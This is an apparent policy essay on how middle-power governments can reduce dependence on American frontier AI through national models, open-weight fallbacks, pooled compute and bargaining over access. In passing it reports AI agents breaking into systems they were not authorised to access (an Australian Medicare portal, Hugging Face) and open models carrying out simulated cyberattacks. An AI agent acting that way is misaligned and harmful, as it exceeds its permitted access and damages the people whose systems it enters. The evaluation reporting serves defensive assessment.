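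Leicht's alternative also has a gap. Better rules on how Australians use AI would not have prevented the Medicare breach, since nobody in Australia was using the agent. Stronger defences would have helped, but the government would still have needed OpenAI to explain what the agent had done. His complaint about wasting influence on altruistic projects doesn't really apply here, because a country that wants to know who broke into its servers is acting in its own interest. The complaint applies better to attempts to slow down or redirect American development.

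Reporting duties may therefore be the most promising kind of rule for a country with a small market. Such a country could require developers to send it the parts of their EU incident reports that concern its own systems. Developers will already have written those reports, so the duty would add very little work and give them little reason to withdraw from the country.

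## Would building its own models, or running open ones, make a country less dependent?

A country with its own copy of a model doesn't need a foreign company's or government's permission to use it. It can get a copy by training a frontier model, alone or with other countries, or by downloading an open-weight model and running it on domestic hardware. This costs anywhere from a few million dollars for one working copy of a large open model to hundreds of billions for a serious attempt at the frontier. In every case the government still has to find out whether the model is safe.

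### What would a national frontier model cost?

Governments are slow to approve budgets, build data centres and hire researchers, so the growth in training costs matters more to them than today's price. Woodward and Rogoyski cite cost growth of 3.5-fold a year since 2020, or 2.4-fold a year counting from 2016. If a country needed four years to get ready, the training run it had to match would cost about 150 times as much at the faster rate and 33 times as much at the slower one. Woodward and Rogoyski think growth may be slowing as power, capital and data run short, but even if the cost only doubled each year, it would be 16 times as high after four years.

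The table compares what the two best-funded developers have raised with what some governments have committed. The company totals come from The Economist, the EU figure from ECFR, the Indian one from Chatham House and the rest from Woodward and Rogoyski.

| Who | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Well over $100bn | Funding raised so far |
| Anthropic | Well over $100bn | Funding raised so far, including $65bn in one round in May 2026 |
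| United Arab Emirates | About $148bn | AI investment at home and abroad since early 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100bn | Planned investment through its state AI company, mainly in data centres |
| European Union | €20bn | "Gigafactories", large shared computing centres |
| United Kingdom | £2bn | Expanding public computing power twentyfold by 2030 |
| India | $1.25bn | National AI strategy |

The comparison is a little unfair to the governments, because the companies also spend this money on serving millions of customers. But the companies' own funding is only part of what they can draw on. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* forecasts that five American technology companies will make more than $700 billion of capital investments in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. The budget for India's entire strategy equals about sixteen hours of that investment.

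The United Arab Emirates has spent on AI on the scale of the American companies but still depends on them. It has produced its own open-weight models, Falcon, and agreed a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus that will run on American chips. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

Relying on American chips is safer than relying on an American model, though. If the US government stopped chip sales to the UAE, the chips already installed would keep working for years, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours. The chips would gradually become outdated, but the country would have time to react.

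Britain is rich and has good researchers, but it is far from the frontier. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. The government plans a £750 million national supercomputer for 2030. The Economist reports that new data centres in Britain wait an average of three years for a grid connection, compared with two years in the United States and three and a half in Germany and South Korea.

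Staff are another problem, because they account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model and the American companies can outbid most governments for them. Britain had a frontier laboratory, DeepMind, but Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million.

The UK government's science advisers want Britain to keep its access to the best foreign AI systems while developing some capabilities of its own, rather than try to match the frontier. In an October 2026 letter to the AI minister, the Council for Science and Technology warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little say in how the technology develops, CNA reported. The council suggested exploring a publicly governed British model for researchers, start-ups and public services. A consortium of British companies was already building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, for release in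 late 2026.

Adapting an existing open model to a national language or a field like health could be worthwhile. Foreign developers may never do it, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it costs only a few million dollars. But a British bank that had lost access to Fable 5 in June would have found such a model a poor replacement.

### Leicht's case for an all-out attempt

Anton Leicht argues that middle powers should stop trying to regulate American developers. In *The Moonshot*, written days after the June cut-off, Leicht (2026) also works out what it would take to compete with them. He argues that a country needs its own frontier model if the best AI systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage and the United States is too unpredictable to rely on. If both are true, he considers anything cheaper "sovereignty theatre".

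He disputes both conditions himself, although he thinks the evidence for them is growing. In an earlier essay, *Import Imperatives*, he called building models at all costs a waste of time and resources. He preferred combining national models somewhat behind the frontier with varied deals to import the best ones.

Leicht told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a joint project would cost about $500 billion over four years and need around 3 million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell-class chips. He called these educated guesses, but they are roughly in line with other figures. Three million chips would cost $90 billion to $150 billion at the prices Woodward and Rogoyski give for large clusters, and would need four or five gigawatts of power. The rest of the $500 billion would have to pay for power, buildings, staff and newer chips as the first ones aged.

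Europe's existing plans are much smaller. Five gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would together have a sixth of the chips Leicht thinks necessary, and slightly fewer than xAI's Colossus 2, a single American site with some 550,000.

Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders, and $125 billion a year is roughly half a per cent of their combined economic output. He expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to approach Washington first. Each member would pay its full share on the first day, with no way to get it back. The money would go to a company organised like an American AI laboratory, and each government would deal with the company through a single official.

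Even so, the project would at first depend on the United States for its chips and for coding agents, the AI tools that now do much of the programming at frontier companies. Washington could withhold both. It could also threaten the members with tariffs, or offer one of them data centres and an export exemption in return for leaving. Leicht thinks the coalition could use its position in the chip supply chain to resist, but he still expects the project won't happen. Every six months of delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost.

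The Economist argues that a state-backed attempt to catch up "would be doomed", because an effort that spent much less than OpenAI or Anthropic wouldn't be credible, and because governments have a poor record in research that depends on expensive staff and risky bets. It cites Quaero, a rival to Google that the French and German governments announced in 2005 and that few people now remember.

Leicht and The Economist agree about the money but disagree about whether a government-funded company could do the work if it had enough. Quaero is weak evidence because it had nothing like the budget or freedom Leicht proposes. But his plan requires several governments to provide $500 billion and then leave the company alone for four years, through elections and American threats. The Economist is probably right that the plan would fail, even if Leicht is right that nothing cheaper would fully remove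 the dependence.

Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj suggests that the same countries could first bargain together for access to American models. Washington could break up either coalition by drawing away individual members, but a failed negotiation would cost far less than a half-built laboratory.

### Cheaper forms of pooling

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, published on the OECD's AI policy site as its authors' own view, proposes that countries train a model together and run it separately. It compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. The countries would share the large fixed cost of training, and each would then pay to run the model as much as it needed, on its own machines and under its own laws.

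This division makes good economic sense, and once every member had the weights, none could cut off the others. Training is harder because chips working on one model have to exchange results constantly, so a dozen supercomputers in a dozen countries are less useful than one large cluster with the same number of chips. France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol are working on ways to train models across separate sites without moving the data, but nobody has trained a frontier model that way.

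The OECD.AI article is also optimistic about talent. It counts 87 of the world's 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China, but this includes people who have moved to California and may not want to leave.

A better argument for pooling is that training a model a few months behind the frontier takes surprisingly little compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The model scored 148 on Epoch's general capability index. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150 and may have used more than ten times as much compute, although Epoch labels that estimate speculative. South Korea's A.X K1 used about a third as much compute as Kimi K2.5. A group of middle powers could therefore probably afford the compute for a good model, but it would have more trouble finding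 people as skilled as Moonshot's.

ECFR proposes that middle powers seek a different route to the frontier through joint research, for example in robotics. France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative of this sort in November 2025, backed by 30 leading researchers. Under ECFR's plan, countries outside the EU could also use the gigafactories if they paid a share of the cost and gave access to their own machines in return. Joint research is a reasonable use of research money, but a ministry that needs a model next year can't rely on it to produce a breakthrough in time.

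Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier. The model would be useful even if it won no customers from OpenAI, because its main purpose would be to give everyone an alternative.

Leicht objects to a project that follows closely behind the leading laboratories. If it does all its own research, it costs almost as much as a frontier laboratory and produces a worse model. If it copies the leaders, it needs to see what they are doing, which they may stop showing. He also doubts that Washington would tolerate a project that made each dangerous capability available to everyone within months. These objections are strongest against a model four months behind. A model a year behind would be cheaper and less threatening, but also less useful in a crisis.

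Countries have already pooled computing power on a small scale to run a model. Apertus, an open model built in Switzerland, runs on computers at cloud companies and public computing centres in countries including Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia, according to the Taipei Times (2025). If one of these providers dropped out, the others could keep running it because they all have the weights.

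### What does Galileo show?

Supporters of a sovereign model can point to Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe built because the United States could cut off its access to GPS. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, but Europe was a close ally and had never lost GPS altogether. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises of access to AI are even harder to believe, because private companies own the models and have duties to shareholders as well as to their government.

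Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, is good evidence that allies may want their own frontier model, but much weaker evidence that they could build one. The EU approved Galileo in 2002 and offered the first services in December 2016, and the AI frontier moves too fast for a fourteen-year schedule.

European companies could also build most of what Galileo needed, whereas for an AI project Europe would have to buy chips from the United States, the country it wanted to stop depending on. Galileo was useful even while GPS was working, because a phone can combine signals from both to get a more accurate position. A user with access to the best American model gains much less from also having a slightly worse European one.

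Privacy, though, gives a country more reason to want its own AI system than its own satellite navigation system. A GPS receiver doesn't transmit anything, so the satellites' operator can't see who is using it or for what, whereas every request to a hosted model goes to the developer's servers. But a country can keep its requests private by running an existing model at home, without training its own.

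### Running an open model at home

Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for large clusters imply a price of $30,000 to $50,000 a chip, so 64 chips would cost between $2 million and $3 million. A small buyer would probably pay more, and electricity and staff are extra. Each installation can serve only a limited number of users at a time. Woodward and Rogoyski budget tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for a system that could handle sensitive government work and critical infrastructure. At the same chip prices, $100 million would buy enough chips to run 30 to 50 copies of Kimi K3.

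A country that already has a data centre with spare power could probably have an open model running within months. It would still depend on other countries for chips and newer models, but nobody abroad could switch off the model it had. Chatham House considers relying on foreign open-source models significantly better than relying on foreign closed ones.

A country that fell back on open models would give up some capability. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the most capable open models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months and 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public tests with results on private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen, and found that the public tests understated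 the gap by almost a factor of two.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open models trail the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in October, based on GLM-5.3, but it used different tests, so the two estimates don't show that the gap had widened again.

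These lags measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones, so they don't predict how long open models will take to catch up with today's closed ones. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever seen, and the institute warned that its result didn't predict when open models would match them.

A four-month lag is tolerable for most office work and for much of cyber defence, such as sorting through logs or checking code for common mistakes. In June, customers who lost Fable 5 didn't need an open model, because Anthropic's older models were still available. Open models would matter much more if the US government withdrew all American models or if one country lost access for years.

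### The Kimi K3 assessment

Kimi K3 is the strongest candidate for such a fallback that British and American government testers have examined together. It can process text and images and take in about a million tokens at once. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and before it published the weights. The testers therefore had to use a hosted version, which limited the tests they could run. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence that lets others run the model on their own hardware, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

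In the simulated company network, the leading American models reached step 28.5 of 32 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 40 per cent. That success still matters because only closed models had completed this attack in the institutes' tests before.

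The simulation was easier than a real attack in several ways. The testers gave the model a foothold in the network and had built an attack path for it to find. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is also uncertain because it comes from a single set of 41 tasks. The testers concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone had given it access and told it to.

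The difference between the models would be smaller for an ordinary customer than it was for the testers, because the American models' outer safeguards would make them refuse some of the work. Kimi K3's weak safeguards make it more dangerous in a criminal's hands, but they can also help a defender who needs to test an attack on his own network. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

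### Why owning a model doesn't make it safe

A ministry that runs Kimi K3 takes on much of the responsibility that a closed model's developer would have. It has to decide what to block, watch for misuse and keep agents within their limits. Moonshot warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and recommends spelling out what it mustn't do. If the ministry's agent broke into someone else's server, the ministry would have the logs. It would have to notice the problem itself, but it wouldn't have to wait for a company in San Francisco to email it, as Australia did after the Medicare breach.

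Open weights make testing easier. A government can run any test without asking the developer, examine the model's internal activity, and retrain it to see what changes. The model also stays the same until the government changes it, so last year's results still apply, whereas a company can update a hosted model the day after a test. However, this work takes expert staff, and having the weights doesn't reveal what data the developer used for training. Testers can also look for hidden faults but can't prove that a model has none.

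If they find one, nobody can recall the model. Anthropic could add a new classifier to Fable 5 and protect every customer at once. The publisher of an open model can release a corrected version, and a government can repair its own copy, but attackers can keep using the old version or train the safeguards out of either one.

In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. A country that welcomes open models as insurance therefore also has to patch its systems faster, even if it never uses an open model itself.

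A model built at home needs testing as much as a foreign one. The government can require the developer, by law or as a condition of funding, to give domestic testers complete access, including to versions in internal use. UK AISI has no such right over the American models it tests. But a government that has spent billions on a national model will be reluctant to hear that it's dangerous, so the testers need to be independent of the ministry that paid for it. Countries that adapt a foreign open model should also test the adapted version, because further training can unintentionally weaken safeguards.

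A national model does not make other countries' models safer. Even if Australia had owned an excellent one in June 2026, OpenAI's agent could still have got into the Medicare portal.

### Will the open releases continue?

Most of the best open models come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them. Some already keep the weights of certain models private. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a hosted service, although Alibaba publishes the weights of other Qwen models. A company may withhold weights because it wants to charge for its best work or because Beijing orders it to. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that Beijing might give such an order if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

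Such a decision wouldn't affect the copies people already had, but those copies would fall further behind the frontier. A model four months behind today would be sixteen months behind in a year. American companies publish open models too, but usually not their best. OpenAI released an open model in the same week as GPT-5 in August 2025, and the open model scored nine points lower on Epoch's index.

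Chinese developers may also depend on American ones more than they appear to. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that Moonshot used distillation, training its model on the answers of a stronger one. If open models improve partly this way, they will fall further behind when American companies keep their strongest models for internal use. The evidence that Moonshot used distillation is thin, though, and it doesn't show that the company needed to.

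The United States could also restrict open models. In July 2026, after reports that the government was considering limits on Chinese open models, an association of smaller technology companies wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and member companies to defend access to them. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. A limit on American cloud companies would also affect many foreign users, who rent chips from those companies to run these models.

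Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to download and store the weights while they lawfully can, and to keep enough hardware to run them. An agreement with a cloud company to provide Kimi K3 is less secure, since that company may be under American or Chinese control. The shared model that Silicon Continent proposes would also protect middle powers by giving them a source of new open weights even if both producer states stopped publishing them.

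### The layered strategy and its weakest layer

Woodward and Rogoyski don't think any one of these measures is enough. They recommend six layers: negotiated guarantees of access to frontier models, domestic hardware for running models, open-weight models as a fallback, computing power shared with neighbours, trained staff, and basic cyber security. Important organisations should use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and keep one open model ready. They should also practise switching to it, because an untested fallback may not work when it is needed.

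The plan fits the evidence fairly well. It avoids a race that most countries can't afford, and most of it would be useful even if the US government never cut anyone off again. Woodward and Rogoyski expect spending on the basic security of critical systems to buy more protection today than spending on training a model. They estimate that independent testing and skilled staff would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Many middle powers could afford that, but a poor country might have to share the cost with others.

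The weakest layer is the guarantee of access. It is the only layer that would keep a country supplied with the best models, and no country can provide it alone or with its neighbours, as it can the other layers. Woodward and Rogoyski want guarantees that include published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and a remedy if the producer state breaks them. A promise from Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't be enough, because an American export order would override it. Leicht said in the weeks after the cut-off that he didn't think any existing deal between a middle power and the United States or its AI companies included guaranteed access. Britain had already paid for public computing power, a testing institute and a national model when it lost Fable 5 on the same evening as everyone else.

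## What can middle powers bargain with, and for what?

Only Washington can promise lasting access to American models, and it has little reason to do so without getting something in return. Some middle powers are home to suppliers that American AI companies need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea is a leader in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an essay on strategies built around such positions, defines leverage as the ability to alter or constrain a leading power's decisions. Leverage comes from the risk that a country will use its position, so a threat that would mostly hurt the country making it gives that country little leverage.

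### What the assets are worth

| Asset | Main holders | How hard it is to replace | What using it would cost the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands, with other suppliers in Europe and Japan | Very hard; ASML has no rival for the most advanced machines | Lost exports, and shortages in friendly countries |
| Chip fabrication | Taiwan | Very hard for several years | A quarrel with the country it relies on for defence |
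| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Hard in the short run | Lost exports and strain on the US alliance |
| Energy and data-centre sites | Gulf states, Norway and other Nordic countries | Fairly easy, because companies can build elsewhere | Lost investment, or an idle building |
| Industrial data | Japan, South Korea, Germany | Hard to copy, though China collects its own | Slower progress in its own factories |
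| Large markets | EU, Japan, India | Hard, because developers need the revenue | Local users get models late or not at all |

A Dutch ban on selling ASML's machines would be the most damaging of these threats, but it is not very credible. Much of the harm would fall on chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea before it reached an American AI laboratory. The effects would also be slow, since chip factories could keep using the machines they already have. Brookings points out that American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment made abroad with American technology. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, concedes that such a ban might not serve Dutch or European interests and calls it a "desperation move".

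Brookings thinks middle powers shouldn't use these positions to apply pressure. Even a carefully presented coalition might face American licence conditions on chips, stricter terms in cloud contracts, trade measures against its semiconductors or pressure through security ties. Brookings would rather make the mutual dependence more visible and better organised, so that both sides have a reason for restraint. That seems right for ordinary times, though the dependence will restrain Washington only if Washington thinks middle powers might act on it.

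Threats sometimes work. When Trump threatened to invade Greenland, European leaders stood by Denmark and prepared trade counter-measures, and he settled for a security pact, according to Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order*. Financial markets had also reacted ferociously, so the European threat was not the only pressure on him. That threat was believable because Danish territory was at stake, whereas no government would stop a major export to get two AI models back a few days sooner. Leverage from chipmaking may therefore help deter a long or general cut-off, but it would have done little about the June cut-off.

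A threat to change suppliers is easier to carry out. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* proposes small alliances, such as one between India, France and Japan, that could turn to open-weight models if Washington restricted access. Banks and ministries could switch one at a time. The strength of the threat depends on how good the open models are, so it is weakest for tasks where the best American models are furthest ahead.

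Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that countries can gain leverage just by using frontier AI more, because companies would then lose more revenue by cutting them off. But a cutoff would also do more harm to those countries. A country that had put Fable 5 into every hospital would have been more valuable to Anthropic and would have suffered more on 12 June. Adoption strengthens a country's bargaining position mainly if the country can also switch to another supplier.

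Industrial data is an easier asset to use, because its owner can sell the benefits without handing over the data. In federated training, each factory trains a copy of a model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model. Brookings sees this as a way for competing Japanese manufacturers to improve a common model while their raw data stays in the plant. A foreign developer might accept conditions in return for taking part, but Japan would probably gain more influence over AI for robots than over a general-purpose model like Claude.

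These assets may also lose value. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that middle powers will lose significant diplomatic leverage if companies from the superpowers automate large parts of their economies. A country with something to trade should probably trade it early.

### What could they ask for?

Bargaining for "access" is too vague, because a supplier can fail a customer in several ways, of which Leicht distinguishes three. A developer may raise its prices, as any software vendor might. It may also ration its service, because every answer uses computing power that it could otherwise devote to training or to customers at home. At worst, the developer or its government may cut the country off.

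Price rises, rationing and a cut-off each call for different terms. A country can limit price rises by staying able to change suppliers, and rationing by buying from several providers with data centres in different places. It can't stockpile AI capability as it can oil. To guard against a cut-off, Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres, with contracts that let sensitive government work run there, and a developer such as Mistral as a shared European fallback.

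Leicht told 80,000 Hours that countries should ask for access at least equal to that of the US commercial market. This is a good demand, but it would not have helped in the first two weeks of the June cut-off, when American customers had also lost both models. Countries therefore also need advance notice of any withdrawal and a statement of reasons, with a shorter notice period for real emergencies.

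Those terms deal with access. To depend less on others for assurance, a country would also need shared test results, places for its own evaluators, and prompt incident reports. Anthropic agreed to similar terms with the US government after the June dispute, including early access to some models and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. Other countries could ask for much the same, and Anthropic could hardly call the terms unworkable.

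Incident reports would be the easiest thing for AI companies to give. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI had to work out what its agent had done whether or not it told Australia, and telling Australia sooner would have done it little harm apart from embarrassment. A place for a national evaluator is harder to obtain, since American export law might require the US government's permission.

### What existing agreements contain

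| Agreement | What it offers | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's agreements with developers | Testing, often before release | Voluntary, and the White House interfered with it in September |
| The UAE's arrangements with the US | Chips, a data-centre campus and access to advanced models | American export conditions |
| OpenAI's Stargate deals with countries | Infrastructure and some access | Too limited to supply a whole economy |
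| UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal | The nearest thing to a broad framework for access, in Leicht's view | Stalled |
| Pax Silica | Cooperation on minerals, chips, energy and computing | Directed mainly at American interests |

Most of these arrangements lack equal commercial access, and neither Leicht nor Brookings says that any of them gives a country notice before it loses access or a right to incident reports. Britain's agreements come closest on safety. Because an American export order overrides any company's promise, the US government would have to bind itself in a way that would hold even if the White House changed its position.

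ECFR says the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, despite the two countries' "special relationship". Leicht admired much of the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal and regretted that it had stalled. An agreement that covers both AI and trade gives a small country more to offer, but a trade dispute can then hold up the AI part.

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure the supply chain for AI. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the EU, which joined in late June after France had opposed it. Around then, the US government was deciding whether to restore Fable 5, so it would have been a good moment for Europeans to ask for a guarantee, but Brookings reports none.

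Signing up could also limit a country's other options. In August, Reuters reported on a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of a related statement on AI. According to the draft, a country can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft's immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation with 29 founding members, including Kazakhstan, which had also signed Pax Silica. But the wording could also cover an independent group of middle powers. The draft is undated and Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone would send it, so it is better evidence of what some officials wanted than of American policy.

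### Four ways to get a better deal

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four approaches: specialise, align, share sovereignty or hedge. It appeared in February, four months before the Anthropic cut-off, so the cut-off is a useful test of its advice.

A country that specialises tries to become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as Taiwan did in making chips. Chatham House advises governments to concentrate on one or two existing strengths and trade them for long-term access to models or computing power. They should also be able to block foreign takeovers like Google's purchase of DeepMind. Taiwan's TSMC has been in business since 1987, and choosing a speciality now is hard because nobody knows which one will matter as much in the 2030s.

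Aligning means committing to one superpower in return for preferential treatment. Chatham House's example is the UAE, which used its money, energy and location to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre project. The paper calls this a bet that the superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. In June, close allies of the United States lost access for 18 days. Chatham House had already recommended a written agreement covering mutual obligations, access guarantees and the grounds for suspension, without which an ally has only its good relations to rely on.

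Countries can share sovereignty by pooling money, rules or purchasing, as EU members do. Chatham House thinks a few Nordic or Gulf states could coordinate more easily than a bloc as large as the EU. Membership in a group also makes it harder for a superpower to single out one country. But middle powers differ widely. In January, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on them to unite, and nine months later, Hindustan Times reported, the response was patchy. Some governments in the global south have always regarded the United States as a bully and don't share Canada's regret for the old order.

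Japan hedges by combining Nvidia chips and American cloud services with domestic telecoms companies and Japanese-language models. Chatham House recommends requiring in contracts that systems from different suppliers work together, and setting aside money to switch suppliers quickly. Hedging would have helped most in June, because the order would have barely disrupted a bank that could switch from Fable 5 to another model that evening. But hedging requires skilled staff and may make Washington, Beijing and Brussels suspicious in areas such as defence.

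A country can pursue more than one of these options. South Korea could specialise in memory chips, buy models from several suppliers and join other governments in asking for incident reports. Close alignment is the hardest to combine with the other options if Washington adopts the position in the draft letter.

### Which future should they plan for?

The best approach also depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, starts from two unknowns. These are how fast the frontier advances and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives.

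In the scenario called Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. More computing power keeps producing much better models, and American companies learn to stop rivals from copying them through distillation. The United States also keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls. It then has the motive and the ability to restrict its best models, and countries without a place in the supply chain have little to offer in return for access. Judging by their names, the other three scenarios are Tiered Access (slow progress, large gap), Transform or Die (fast progress, small gap) and Adopt for Advantage (slow progress, small gap).

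South Korea shows how much the advice can change. It has leading memory-chip makers, strong manufacturers and several models of its own, but none at the frontier. The first row below follows the Carnegie article's advice, and the others apply the same two variables to South Korea's position.

| Progress | Gap | What South Korea should do first |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Use its place in the memory supply chain to secure access to the best models |
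| Slow | Large | Negotiate a detailed long-term agreement, while building up its own testers |
| Fast | Small | Run open models at home, speed up security patching and refit factories quickly |
| Slow | Small | Spread AI through industry and improve its Korean-language models |

If American models were far ahead, South Korea's A.X K1 would be a poor substitute for them. If the gap were small, its successors might be good enough for most public services, and the government would have less need to bargain with Washington. Either way, South Korea would want to protect its memory business. Winter-Levy and his co-authors similarly conclude that positions in the supply chain are useful in almost every future and most useful in the dangerous ones.

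It isn't obvious which row describes late 2026. Open models are only months behind, but the capability gap is roughly that delay multiplied by the speed of progress. In early 2026, open models were four months and 8 points behind on Epoch AI's capability index. If progress doubled in speed and the delay stayed at four months, they would be about 16 points behind. Faster progress can therefore push a country towards Chokepoint World even if the delay doesn't grow. The Carnegie article says that its two variables aren't fully independent and that the world may move from one scenario to another.

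A government could use the scheme by deciding in advance what would change its mind. For example, South Korea might press harder for access guarantees if its engineers found that open models were falling further behind on the tasks its companies care about.

### Data centres in return for access

Leicht's preferred bargain is "compute-for-access". American developers need more data centres to run their models for customers. A middle power with land and electricity could build them quickly and ask for guaranteed access to frontier models in return. He favours a deal with the companies rather than the US government, because an unrelated dispute could end a treaty. If Washington later tried to cut off the country's access, the companies would lobby for an exemption to protect their investments there.

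Forethought makes a similar case and adds that foreign data centres could strengthen AI companies against their own government. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests why a company might want that.

Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European digital infrastructure, replies that such a bargain would deepen Europe's capture by American technology companies. One reason for concern is that grid connections and cheap electricity are scarce, so a country that gives them to OpenAI can't also give them to a European company. It would also be odd to respond to fears of American control by giving American companies more of the infrastructure.

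The June order strengthens the objection. The Commerce Department's letter covered foreign users anywhere, so a data centre in Norway running Fable 5 would have had to block Norwegians from using it. The Norwegian government could have cut off the electricity in response, but that wouldn't have restored access to the model. Hosting data centres lets a country threaten to shut them down, but it doesn't give the country control over the models they run.

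The bargain also depends on who pays for the data centre. An American company that has spent billions on a site has a good reason to keep the host government happy, but if taxpayers funded it and the company leaves, the government is left with an expensive, empty building. Leicht himself doubts that government-led data centres are very profitable where energy is expensive. His bargain therefore looks much better for Norway than for Germany, and better if the developer puts up most of the money.

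Judging by the June order, a company's lobbying may shorten a cut-off for its foreign customers but can't prevent one. Anthropic obeyed the order within hours, and its talks with the government restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first.

### Buying together

Brookings proposes that governments bargain as customers. EU public authorities spend about 2 trillion euros a year on goods, services and works, around 13.6 per cent of the EU's economic output. Only a small part of that could go on AI, but 1 per cent would be 20 billion euros, twice the public money available in July's tender for AI gigafactories.

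Under this plan, European, Japanese and South Korean governments would commit a fixed share of their spending in certain categories for several years and open their tenders to one another's companies. A company with guaranteed orders can borrow against them and build a product before it has a large market, much as Airbus did with its first airline customers. Brookings contrasts this with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards and pilot projects but had little capital and nobody responsible for delivering a product.

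Brookings suggests starting with industrial AI for places such as hospitals, ports and power grids, where buyers may care more about who controls a system than about its price. It proposes building on Noetra, a Japanese project in which 44 companies and organisations are investing to develop models for robots. Noetra's planned cluster would still use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the plan would reduce dependence only in some areas. World trade rules also restrict discrimination against foreign suppliers, though Brookings thinks governments could make more use of the security exceptions.

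The plan takes time, since Noetra doesn't expect its robotics-oriented model until around fiscal year 2030. A hospital that needs the best available model to search its code for flaws next month would get more help from Leicht's bargain. The plan and the bargain could work together, but they compete for political attention and sometimes for electricity.

Much of the disagreement stems from different forecasts. Leicht expects open models to fall further behind, which would make access to American models worth large concessions. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* assumes that the American lead gives Washington a limited and probably shrinking amount of time to shape how AI spreads. If that is right, a country that gives up scarce electricity for a long-term guarantee may regret it. Caffarra's objection is also stronger if European suppliers could meet most needs once they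 had customers. But if companies soon need the best model to stay competitive, waiting for those suppliers could be the worse mistake.

### Can bargaining win safety as well?

These proposals are mostly about access, and more access doesn't necessarily make a country safer. Guaranteed access could even reduce safety. If testers find that a new model will help anyone make a biological weapon, its developer should be able to withdraw it at once, even if a contract promises a foreign government access. A sensible agreement would allow such withdrawals but require the same treatment for American and foreign users, and let the foreign government's testers see the evidence.

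Middle powers could ask for safety terms in the same negotiations, while they have something the other side wants. A data-centre agreement could require a developer to warn the host country within 72 hours of learning that its agents had got into a computer system there. OpenAI, for example, is responsible for its agents whichever data centre they run in, so the duty should cover all of them. Governments that buy AI jointly could put the same clause into every contract. If one Australian ministry asks for it, a developer may give up the sale, but it would find it harder to refuse a dozen governments. The clause wouldn't bind a developer that sold them nothing.

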